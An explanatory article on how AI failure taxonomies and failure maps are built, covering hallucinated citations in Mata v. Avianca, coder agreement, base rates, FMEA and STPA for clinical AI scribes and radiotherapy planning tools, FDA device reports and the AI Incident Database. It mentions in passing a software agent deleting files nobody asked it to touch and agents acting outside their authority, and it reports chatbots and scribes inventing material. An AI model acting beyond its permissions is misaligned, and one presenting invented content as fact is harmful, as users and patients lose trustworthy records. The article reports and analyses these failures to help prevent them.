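# Mapping AI failures to sectors, harms and tasks: how failure taxonomies are built and used to decide what to fix first

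## What a failure map contains and how one is made

A failure taxonomy classifies the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the people using them, go wrong. Engineers, regulators and researchers draw up these taxonomies because AI fails in many different ways and no organisation can work on all of them at once. For example, a chatbot invents a source, a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, or a software agent deletes files nobody asked it to touch. A failure map cross-tabulates a taxonomy with the sector where people use the system, the task it performs, the harm that follows, the group that suffers it, or several of these. It is meant to help someone decide where an intervention, meaning any step that prevents a failure, catches it or limits its harm, would do the most good.

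### One failure taken apart

On 1 March 2023 Peter LoDuca, a New York lawyer, filed a brief in federal court opposing Avianca's request to dismiss his client's injury claim as too late. The client, Roberto Mata, said a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The brief cited court decisions that did not exist. LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz had researched and written it using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had made up the decisions and the quotations from them. This account comes from *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), the ruling in which the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

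The failure mode, the specific thing that went wrong, was that ChatGPT invented legal authorities. The failure causes are the conditions that produced it, and several of them came from the lawyers rather than the software. Schwartz testified that he believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". LoDuca, who signed the brief, read it for style and did not look up any of the decisions. The task was legal research, and the sector was law. The harms fell mostly on people who had not used the chatbot. Castel listed the time and money the airline spent exposing the fakes, the court's lost time, the loss of arguments Mata's side might have made from real precedents, and the harm to the reputations of the judges falsely named as authors.

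The elements should be kept separate because each has a different remedy. A developer can make the model invent less, a firm can require someone to look up every citation, and a court can punish. Misjudging the cause can mean wasting effort on the wrong remedy. Schwartz knew of free websites for finding decisions. He searched for one of the invented cases, failed to find it, and submitted it to the court anyway. His firm lacked a rule against citing cases that nobody can find, and a better search tool would not have helped him much.

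One incident can therefore fit in several taxonomies at once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes schemes that classify why an incident occurred from schemes that classify the damage it did, and considers both useful because they describe different things. Mixing them in a single list makes the counts unreliable. If "no human check", "invented citation" and "financial loss" are alternatives in the same list, Mata's brief belongs under all three, and the count for each depends on which one the analyst happened to notice.

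### From a list to a map

Suppose a law firm collects 88 failures of its AI tools over a year and sorts them by failure mode and by task. The figures are invented.

| Failure mode | Searching case law | Summarising documents | Drafting letters | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a source | 30 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Misstates a real source | 12 | 25 | 3 | 40 |
| Discloses confidential details | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |

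The breakdown by task gives the firm a reason to start with invented sources, although the right-hand column alone would favor starting with misstated ones. Thirty of the 36 invented sources arose in case-law searches, where looking up every citation before filing would catch nearly all of them with little effort. Looking up citations does little against misstated sources, because the citation is real and only someone who reads the decision will see the mistake. The eleven disclosures in letters might deserve attention before either, if one leaked confidence can lose the firm a client. The table has no column for harm, and adding one could reverse the order.

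Which dimension to add depends on the decision being made. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, pairs each category of failure with the kind of test that can find it. Repeated runs can find answers that vary between attempts, deliberate attacks can find safety failures, and comparison with the retrieved documents can find answers that depart from their sources. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) by where the repair is needed. An engineer may need to fix the software that coordinates the agents, change one agent's role, or supply missing knowledge about the task.

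The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a modest map of the kind of failure in Mata's case, a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. For each decision, he records whether the material was fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, what kind of material it was, and who relied on it. Of the 50 most recent decisions in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Compulsory training for lawyers, the obvious response to Schwartz and LoDuca, would not reach the people representing themselves, who were the larger group.

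### Where the categories come from

An analyst can derive categories from theory and then look for cases that fit, or gather cases and group them until categories emerge. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, combine both approaches in one procedure. They advise someone who knows the field but has few data to begin with theory, and someone with plenty of data but little understanding to begin with cases. The analyst then repeats the process, switching between approaches if it helps, until a round passes in which no categories are added, merged or split. The advice addressed a weakness in earlier work, as they judged that 24 of the 73 published taxonomies they surveyed rested on little more than their creators' sense of what seemed reasonable.

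Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, worked from the top down, choosing their dimensions before coding any examples. They started from a distinction in safety theory between what one observes of a failure, its cause and its nature, and settled on four dimensions: the consequences, the degree of human intent, how preventable the failure was, and the stage of development at which it entered. They classified Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which turned racist within hours of its release on Twitter, as an accident with social consequences for a community, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced at the concept or design stage. Such a scheme can also classify failures that have not happened yet, which was part of their aim. Applying it requires judgement, as they acknowledged for intent and preventability. For example, they define a failure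 as negligent rather than accidental if somebody could have foreseen it, and many people would say Tay's failure was foreseeable.

Researchers build a taxonomy from the bottom up by coding, which means assigning cases to categories under written rules and revising the rules when cases don't fit. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual sequence for 385 faults in agent software. It starts with a narrow label for each fault, such as a mismatched parameter or a text that exceeded the model's limit, then groups labels that share a cause, and finally places the groups under a few broad headings that follow the main parts of the system. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) adds explicit rules for the regrouping. Two labels merge if they name the same mechanism, and a category splits if failures that look alike differ in their cause, in the sign that identifies them or in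 their remedy. The splitting rule keeps the taxonomy useful for deciding what to fix, because it stops two problems with different fixes from sharing a name.

Many schemes mix the two directions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted three stages of interaction from existing design guidelines, then used 695 documented incidents to define 12 failure modes within those stages. Two of the researchers started by noting what had gone wrong in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents, and they recoded the set after every revision. The definitions took more than sixteen rounds to settle. In one revision they separated failures that a user sees but has no time to stop from failures that continue after the user has tried to stop them. They also went back to 280 records that their search had passed over. Twenty-three belonged in the study, and all of them fitted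 the existing modes. This is decent evidence that the 12 modes cover the public record, but not that they cover failures that never became public.

Both routes create a taxonomy rather than uncover a correct one that already existed. Nickerson and colleagues aim for a useful one, so they ask the analyst to define its purpose first. In their example, a computer buyer who cares about processing power needs a different classification of the same machines than a buyer who cares about ease of use.

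### What makes categories usable

Under Nickerson and colleagues' strict definition, a taxonomy consists of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, and every case takes exactly one value on each dimension. The values on a dimension must therefore cover every case without overlapping. Categories should also have the same level of detail. If a list contains both "wrong answer" and "invented citation", the first includes the second, and coders will choose between them by personal preference.

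These demands are hard to satisfy together. An analyst can always cover every incident by adding an "other" category, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme organised by technology and written before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents there. They consider it an open problem whether categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

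An incident can also involve more than one kind of failure. In a case before a federal court in Maine in May 2026, Charlotin recorded one fabricated decision, one false quotation and one misrepresented decision in a single lawyer's filing. Allowing only one label would leave out two of these three errors. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each incident every label that its sources supported. The labels' shares then add up to more than 100 per cent, so readers cannot treat them as parts of a whole. The scheme is still logically sound, because each label is a separate yes-or-no dimension. The alternative is to count a unit smaller than the incident. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* uses the "episode", which is one fault with its symptoms. It found more than one episode in 301 of the 467 bug reports and proposed code changes that contained qualifying failures.

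### Measuring whether coders agree

If two people apply the same rules to the same cases and reach different answers, the counts in a map depend on who did the counting. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two coders who tossed coins would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that share:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders read 100 incidents, decide whether each involved an invented source, and agree on 85, Po is 0.85. Suppose each coder answers yes about half the time. By chance, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both would say no in another 0.25, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the coders achieved 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is full agreement, and 0 is chance level.

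The correction for chance agreement lowers kappa most when failures are rare. Suppose the coders still agree on 85 incidents, but one answers yes for only 10 and the other for 11. Because both nearly always answer no, they would usually agree by chance, so Pe rises to about 0.81 and kappa falls to about 0.2. They agree on 85 per cent of incidents overall but hardly agree on which ones are the rare failures.

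Researchers commonly describe kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons classify broken shoulders, acknowledges that such bands are arbitrary. Basic kappa also assumes mutually exclusive categories, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, so studies with several labels per case tend to report it separately for each label. Wang and colleagues did this for 139 incidents and obtained values from 0.74 to 0.93 for their failure modes. Their two coders had also written the rules, and people working from the codebook alone might agree less. Even a perfect kappa shows only that people apply the categories the same way, not that the categories are useful.

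### Counts and base rates

Imagine that a database holds 50 reported failures from one sector and 5 from another. It is tempting to call the first sector ten times as dangerous, but a count of reports is the product of three things:

reported failures = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures that reach the record

Comparing danger across sectors requires the middle term, the base rate. If the first sector used AI ten million times and the second 100,000 times, they would have 5 and 50 reports per million uses, so the second would have the higher rate despite having fewer reports. Differences in the reporting share can widen the gap. If half of all failures were reported in the first sector and one in a hundred in the second, the true rates would be 10 and 5,000 per million.

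*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by 23 November 2026 Charlotin had found 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material, meaning text that a model made up and presented as fact. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models for most of the decline and thinks the total is small, "all things considered". He may well be right on both points, but judging whether the total is small requires knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants now prepare with AI, and the database has no such figure. It also can't show whether models invented less material or judges noticed and wrote about less of it. His coverage is strongest for the United States because court information is easier to get there, so a ranking of countries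 by number of cases would partly reflect how open their courts are.

A proper rate has a known denominator, so it can be used to compare tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate at 17 to 33 per cent for legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. This figure does not measure the danger to courts, because it leaves out how often lawyers catch errors before filing, and the tools have changed since the study.

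The kinds of evidence used to build failure maps differ mainly in how much they reveal about that denominator. In engineering analysis, specialists go through a system step by step before anything has gone wrong and estimate how each step could fail, often scoring each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability. Incident reports describe actual harm but, like Charlotin's cases, leave out the uses that went well. Usage logs include both failures and successful uses, so an analyst can calculate a failure rate from them, but only for failures visible in the log. They miss, for example, a patient acting on bad advice after the conversation has ended. Expert judgement can cover sectors where nobody keeps records, but it rests on opinion. Legal categories reflect a legislature's decision about which uses or harms carry duties, and they affect what evidence is collected later. The European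 Union's AI Act, for example, requires reports of "serious incidents" and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, defines these mainly by harm that has already occurred. A map built from such reports would omit near misses, however common they were.

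## Failure mode and effects analysis of clinical AI

The term "failure mode" comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers have used since the 1940s to work out how a system could go wrong before it does. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) note in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* that it has been used on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. A hospital can apply it to an AI system before using the system in patient care.

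### From process steps to a priority number

AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide*, written for medical physicists (AAPM is the American Association of Physicists in Medicine), ties every failure mode to a step in a process, so an FMEA starts with a list of steps. A team drawn from the professions involved maps the work, then asks of each step how it could fail, what the effect would be and what might cause it. In the standard procedure, which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out, the team next gives every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

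- Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence (O) is how likely the failure is to happen.
- Detectability (D) is how likely the failure is to slip past the existing checks. The scale runs against its name, since 10 means hardest to catch.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team changes the system or the way people use it to address the failure modes with the highest numbers, then scores them again.

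An AI scribe, for example, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinic note, which the doctor reviews and signs. Three rows of its FMEA might look like this, with invented scores.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the note | Omits an allergy the patient mentioned | Another doctor prescribes the drug | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Draft the note | Gives the wrong visit date | A later reader gets the order of events wrong | 3 | 7 | 9 | 189 |
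| Draft the note | Reverses a decision to stop a drug | The patient keeps taking it | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |

The failure in the third row has happened in practice. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at San Francisco General Hospital, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." One possible cause is an error in the transcript, a step earlier. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from scribe users in a large US hospital system and concluded that transcription errors may create several kinds of risk to patients.

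A team can use pilot data to inform its severity and occurrence scores rather than guess them all. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports omissions in 18 per cent of the checked notes and invented material in 11.5 per cent. Inventions were rarer but more often rated high for potential harm. On a scale from 0 to 5, physicians rated 9 of the 41 notes with inventions at 4 or 5, against 7 of the 64 with omissions. However, the physicians were volunteers judging their own consultations, and they would have missed any omission that they had also forgotten.

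Detectability is harder to measure. Physicians left 14.9 per cent of the notes for which the vendor supplied data unedited, but an unedited note may have been a good one, since 68 per cent of the checked notes raised no concern. To score detectability properly, a hospital would need to know how many of the bad notes went through unchanged.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring scheme for a related task, writing hospital discharge summaries. Eight experts in Geneva drew up 14 failure modes from the literature and their own discussions, and shortened the three scales to five points. Reviewers then applied the scheme to 36 summaries that an openly available language model had written from the records of four patients. After a second round, they reached moderate-to-substantial agreement on which failure modes were present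 and good agreement on severity and detectability. This is encouraging for a method often criticised as subjective, but four patients can supply only a narrow range of failures.

### Why equal numbers can hide unequal risks

The omitted allergy and the wrong date tie, although few doctors would call the two risks equal. Their scores are the same three digits in a different order, and the order doesn't change the product.

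The problem is that severity scores are ordinal, meaning they rank effects without measuring how far apart they are. A 9 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily three times worse. A hospital could just as well label its severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, without changing the order of severity. The third level would then be 4 and the ninth 256, so the omitted allergy would score 5,376 and the wrong date 252. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, it is a poor guide to what to fix.

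Assigning frequencies to the scores shows how two tied errors can differ in risk. Suppose an occurrence of 3 means one note in 2,000 and a 7 means one in 100, while a detectability of 7 means that the doctor misses one such error in ten and a 9 means one in five. The omitted allergy then enters the record once in 20,000 notes and the wrong date once in 500. The date error gets through 40 times as often, so the risks are equal only if a missing allergy does 40 times as much damage. If a missing allergy can kill, it surely does far more than 40 times the damage of a wrong date.

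Louis Anthony Cox made a related argument in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that crosses a few levels of likelihood with a few levels of severity. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and is split at 0.5, a hazard with probability 0.45 and severity 0.45 falls in the lowest cell. A hazard with probability 0.55 and severity 0.10 falls in a higher cell, even though its probability times severity is only 0.055, compared with about 0.20 for the first. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common hazards are mild and rare ones are grave. Errors in clinical notes may well follow this pattern. The ten-point scales of an FMEA have more levels than a typical matrix, which reduces the errors from grouping unlike hazards together, but the spacing between levels is still arbitrary.

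Defenders of FMEA have changed the ranking rule and kept the rest. The simplest change is to review every failure mode above a certain severity, whatever its RPN, which can alter the list considerably. In *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation*, a study of software that outlines organs on scans, automation reduced eight failure modes. Seven had a severity of 7 or more, but only two of the eight had an RPN above 125. A team that acted only on failure modes with an RPN above 125 would have missed at least five of the severe ones.

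In 2019 the main American and German car industry bodies published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an action-priority table. The table assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three scores, giving most weight to severity and then to occurrence. It rates the omitted allergy high and the wrong date low. The table shows how much severity counts, which was hard to see when the scores were multiplied. Because it has only three levels, a team cannot use it to decide which of twenty high-priority failures to fix first. A team with real frequencies can rank them by expected loss and cost, which a later section covers.

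Most hospitals still multiply the ratings for each failure into a risk priority number (RPN) and then choose a cut-off, but the cut-offs vary widely. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents, lists studies that set the high-risk cut-off at 65, 150 and 212.5, in one case with a shorter severity scale. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* treats RPNs above 125 as medium risk and above 250 as high, based on the radiotherapy team's own experience. An RPN of 140 therefore means little outside the department that produced it, though RPNs can still be a reasonable way for one department to sort a long list of failures for discussion.

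### A radiotherapy planning tool, analysed twice

Before radiotherapy, someone must outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan (contouring) and then plan the radiation dose. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, does both automatically once staff have approved a scan and a plan order. Clinicians then review the result, recalculate the dose in their own system and run their usual quality checks.

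*Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) analysed the automated planning tool before its clinical use. The team included physicists, radiation therapists, a physician, specialists in dose planning and quality improvement, and the tool's developers. Over twenty 90-minute meetings, they identified 290 failure modes, of which 164 also occur in manual planning and 126 occur only in the automated workflow. These 126 had a mean risk priority number (RPN) of 56.3 and a maximum of 486. The main causes of the top ten failure modes included operator errors, software errors and automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated result.

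The team acted on the 21 failure modes that scored above 125. They removed unnecessary inputs from the interface and changed the training to stress reviewing automated output. On rescoring, the mean score fell to 33.7 and the maximum to 288. Nealon and colleagues take the fall as evidence that FMEA reduces risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both sets of scores were judgements, and people who have just fixed a problem have reason to believe it is smaller. The highest score was also still more than twice the team's threshold of 125.

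Five years later, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failure modes the experts had missed. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, physicists, software developers and quality engineers prompted four language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for ways the tool could fail. The models produced 190 candidates, and 79 new failure modes remained after the team removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions. The experts scored these without looking at the models' scores. The table shows the three top-ranked failure modes and two ranked lower.

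| Rank | Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User skips a quality check, assuming it has been done | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| 2 | Everyone assumes that a colleague is responsible | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | Nobody has the job of validating contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| 8 | Staff do not fully understand procedures or training | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 |
| 9 | User imports an older draft of the plan | 6 | 2 | 6 | 72 |

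Only the first three exceeded 125, and all three concern who is responsible for checking. A more accurate contouring model would fix none of them. Naming a person to validate each set of contours takes little effort and directly addresses the third.

Ranks 8 and 9 show the same problem as the allergy and the date. Poorly understood training scored 9 for severity and 8 for occurrence, but it has the same RPN, 72, as a much rarer and milder failure because the team thought that poorly understood training was certain to be noticed. Nair and colleagues showed the top ten to two groups of users in South Africa, who considered poorly understood training a low risk in their own centres but called the accidental export of a wrong plan a practical concern. They said that their physicists and oncologists already check every plan, but accepted that believing the tool "has already checked everything"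 could lead to complacency.

The models scored the same 79 failure modes much higher than the experts did, with a mean RPN of 110 against 36. Most of the gap came from the severity and detectability scores. The models are now dated, and newer ones might score differently, but the comparison shows how much the RPN for the same system can vary with the scorer.

Human teams at different hospitals also score the same risks differently. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) had teams at eight European centres score the same imaginary workflow, in which software did everything between the initial scan and a final human review. To make the scores comparable, they divided each one by the centre's highest score on that scale, then multiplied the results as usual. The final review was the riskiest step,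 with an average maximum of 0.46 out of 1, followed by automatic contouring at 0.44. The software that coordinated the steps came last at 0.07. Scores varied widely between centres, so the small gap between the top two is weak evidence that one is riskier than the other. The gap between either of them and the coordinating software is large enough to take seriously.

De Kerf and colleagues explain that review worried the centres because large errors are easy to spot and small ones do little damage, so the reviewer has to catch the errors in between. The skills this takes may fade as the software takes over the work. Their results are also a good argument for a severity-first rule. Treating the wrong patient scored extremely high on severity, but low occurrence and detectability scores kept its overall risk down.

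### Predicted failures and reported ones

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, called MAUDE, which allows a rough comparison with what these teams predicted. Between January 2015 and October 2021 it received 266 reports about 25 devices confirmed to use machine learning. Data capture failed most often. In 218 reports, or 82 per cent, the machine did not acquire a usable scan or signal, typically because a part moved unexpectedly, broke or stopped mid-procedure. Errors in the algorithm's processing accounted for only 25 reports. However, 184 of the 266 reports were about one model of mammography machine, so the 82 per cent reflects problems with that model more than with medical AI in general.

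Device problems accounted for most of the harmful events, but a report of a use problem was more likely to involve harm. Patients were harmed in 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13 per cent) and in 10 of the 18 reports of use problems (56 per cent), a relative risk of 4.2. Reporting rules could explain part of the difference. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could have hurt someone even if it did not, but a user's mistake that hurt nobody may never reach the FDA, which would leave harmless use errors out of the denominator. The harm varied widely in severity, and 23 of the 43 harmful events were extra X-ray exposure, mostly from repeated scans.

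Some reports match the radiotherapy predictions closely. In one, a user planning treatment from home on a small laptop during the pandemic accidentally moved the target area with a click. The person who reviewed and approved the plan did not notice, and the first dose went to the wrong place. Inadequate review was the failure that the European centres feared most. The most common events in the database hardly appear in the Houston analyses, because an FMEA can identify failures only in the steps that the team includes, and the Houston workflow begins with a scan that staff have already approved.

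A single clinic's records can show in more detail whether predicted failures occur. The 2026 study *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* describes such a system's failures on patients with rectal cancer. It mistook a pelvic muscle for a diseased lymph node and an enlarged prostate for the bladder. It also did worse when frail patients lay on their backs, because patients usually lie face down for this scan. De Kerf and colleagues' centres had rated AI models' failure to generalize to unfamiliar cases as the riskiest cause, and these errors look like examples of it. The clinic's list is more useful to an engineer than the general prediction because it identifies the missing information, such as an MRI scan that would have distinguished the muscle from a node.

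Later studies give little reason to expect reliable failure rates from the FDA's records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) involving 36 devices, about 5 per cent of those examined. The other 95 per cent may be safe, little used or seldom reported. Cohen (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on about 950 devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. The way reports are coded is another obstacle. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorts them into 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of which covers all software problems, so a missed tumour and a frozen screen could share a category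 even though they need different fixes.

### When every part works

Five reports in the FDA database concern people who used a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack and got a normal rhythm reading. One of them delayed seeking emergency care as a result. The device can detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and is labelled accordingly, so the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. An FMEA that examined each of the device's functions separately might find nothing wrong, because each function met its specification.

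System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) was designed to find unsafe interactions between people and machines, whether or not any part has failed. It does not score likelihood. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, showing the commands that pass down and the feedback that comes back up. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, or to give it wrongly or at the wrong time, and then looks for scenarios in which that could happen.

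For the AI scribe, the doctor's signature is such a command, since it releases the draft into the patient's record. Signing is unsafe if the note omits one of the patient's allergies. The analyst then looks for feedback that would warn the doctor and finds hardly any, because nothing on the page marks a gap. The software could show the allergies already on file next to the draft, or require an answer about allergies before accepting a signature, rather than relying on doctors to read more carefully.

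In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. They examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for unsuitable content, and use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For data preparation, FMEA produced 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications, and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalized groups, and so make the product worse for artists from those groups. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed elsewhere.

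Only STPA found failures between teams, such as the risk that the staff responsible for ethical requirements would deliver them too late for the engineers to build the filters. Rismani and colleagues attribute this to STPA's attention to human controllers, which is plausible, but the maps also differed. Their FMEA listed six filtering operations, none of which was a handover between teams, whereas the STPA diagram included both teams from the start. The second Houston analysis was an ordinary FMEA, and its three highest scores went to failures of responsibility between colleagues. FMEA can therefore find such problems if the map includes the people involved, though STPA makes it harder to leave those people out.

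For their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues described both methods to 30 practitioners at six companies. The practitioners' reactions suggested that the methods could give risk assessment a structure it lacked, but the interviews also revealed considerable obstacles to using them at the technology industry's pace.

### An FMEA designed for AI

In an abstract published by the European radiotherapy society (ESTRO, 2026), researchers used contouring software at two centres to explore whether the healthcare version of FMEA still suits AI or needs replacing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would keep the method but change its inputs. They sort failures into four levels. At the first, a technical component fails, as when a model makes an unsupported statement. At the second, the loop in which a system plans, acts and checks its work fails, for example by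 skipping a check. At the third, an AI agent acts outside its authority. At the fourth, a network of agents or its governance fails, for instance when one agent's summary drops a fact that the next agent needs.

Their table lists 12 failure modes, each with its level, typical causes, observable signs and controls. For unsound reasoning, the signs include contradictions when the system repeats the same task, and the controls include checking the reasoning before the system acts on it. A correct answer reached by invalid reasoning counts as a failure, but a system succeeds if it recognizes a gap in its reasoning and refers the case to a person. This definition is sensible for a clinical tool because getting one answer right by luck doesn't make the tool reliable for the next patient.

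The table has no columns for severity, occurrence or detectability, so it avoids the arithmetic of the risk priority number (RPN) but cannot rank failures. It names warning signs instead, such as a missing citation, which are more useful to an engineer than a detectability score of 7. To rank the failures, a hospital would have to supply its own severities and frequencies, and Pan and colleagues warn against taking the frequencies from incident reports alone.

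They also say that whenever the model, the prompt, a connected tool or the workflow changes, the organisation should document the change and retest whatever it affects. This requirement may prove the hardest to meet, because commercial AI products change often and hospitals struggle to complete even one analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 processes for FMEA and completed 8. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants did not have time.

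## The AI Incident Database and its competing classifications

Unlike the FDA's records, which cover only medical devices, the AI Incident Database covers AI failures in every sector. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains this public catalogue, which follows the example of a computer security programme that numbers each known software vulnerability so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it belongs. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition of an incident as any alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors group all reports of the same event under one numbered incident. They rely on public sources, so they often lack basic facts, such as how the system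 worked or how many people it harmed.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 additions to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. In September the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose doctor's AI scribe falsely recorded that she took illegal drugs. It also listed a case based on an October 2022 news story, in which a Kansas police lieutenant had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. A rise in new entries can therefore mean that the editors are catching up on old cases.

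The AI Incident Database has no official classification. Its *List of taxonomies* names three, each the responsibility of the outside contributors who built it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this policy rests on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The three taxonomies cover different numbers of incidents. By 2024, 188 incidents had labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, coded nearly 300 incidents for harm between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The labels from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cover 988 incidents in the database's own copy and about 1,600 on MIT's site. Researchers can cross-tabulate causes from one taxonomy with harms from another only for incidents that both teams coded. Later researchers have therefore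 coded parts of the database afresh, for generative AI and for workplace tasks.

### Working back from a system's goal

One incident shows how differently the three schemes treat the same facts. In October 2017 a construction worker, a Palestinian from the West Bank, used Facebook to share a picture of himself with a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*. Israeli police arrested him. Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The AI Incident Database's *Report 1301* is one of 26 accounts its editors have filed together as incident 72.

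Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, used this incident to demonstrate GMF. Their scheme consists of three lists: what the system was for, what technology it used and what technically failed. Press reports nearly always reveal a system's purpose, sometimes reveal how it worked, and seldom reveal why it failed. Coders therefore start with the goal and use it to narrow down the rest:

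1. **Goal.** The coder marks the passages in the reports that bear on the system. For incident 72 they plainly describe translation.
2. **Similar cases.** The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. Here these included Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. **Technology.** One report mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation. Together with the earlier cases and specialists' knowledge of translation systems, this led to the labels "neural network" and "distributional learning", which means learning from patterns in how people use words.
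4. **Technical failure.** The coder searches again for incidents with the same technology and considers what usually goes wrong with it. A report said that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate automatically. The resulting labels were "limited training data" and "distributional bias", a skew in the data from which the system learned.

Coders also mark each label as "known" or "potential." In the AI Incident Database's *GMF* guide, "known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does. Translation and the neural network would be "known," because the reports state both. The two failures fit "potential" better, because the press reports don't examine Facebook's model. Language Log found even the published description of the mistake puzzling. Coders attach the supporting passage to each label and can add their reasoning, so that someone with better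 information can upgrade or remove the label.

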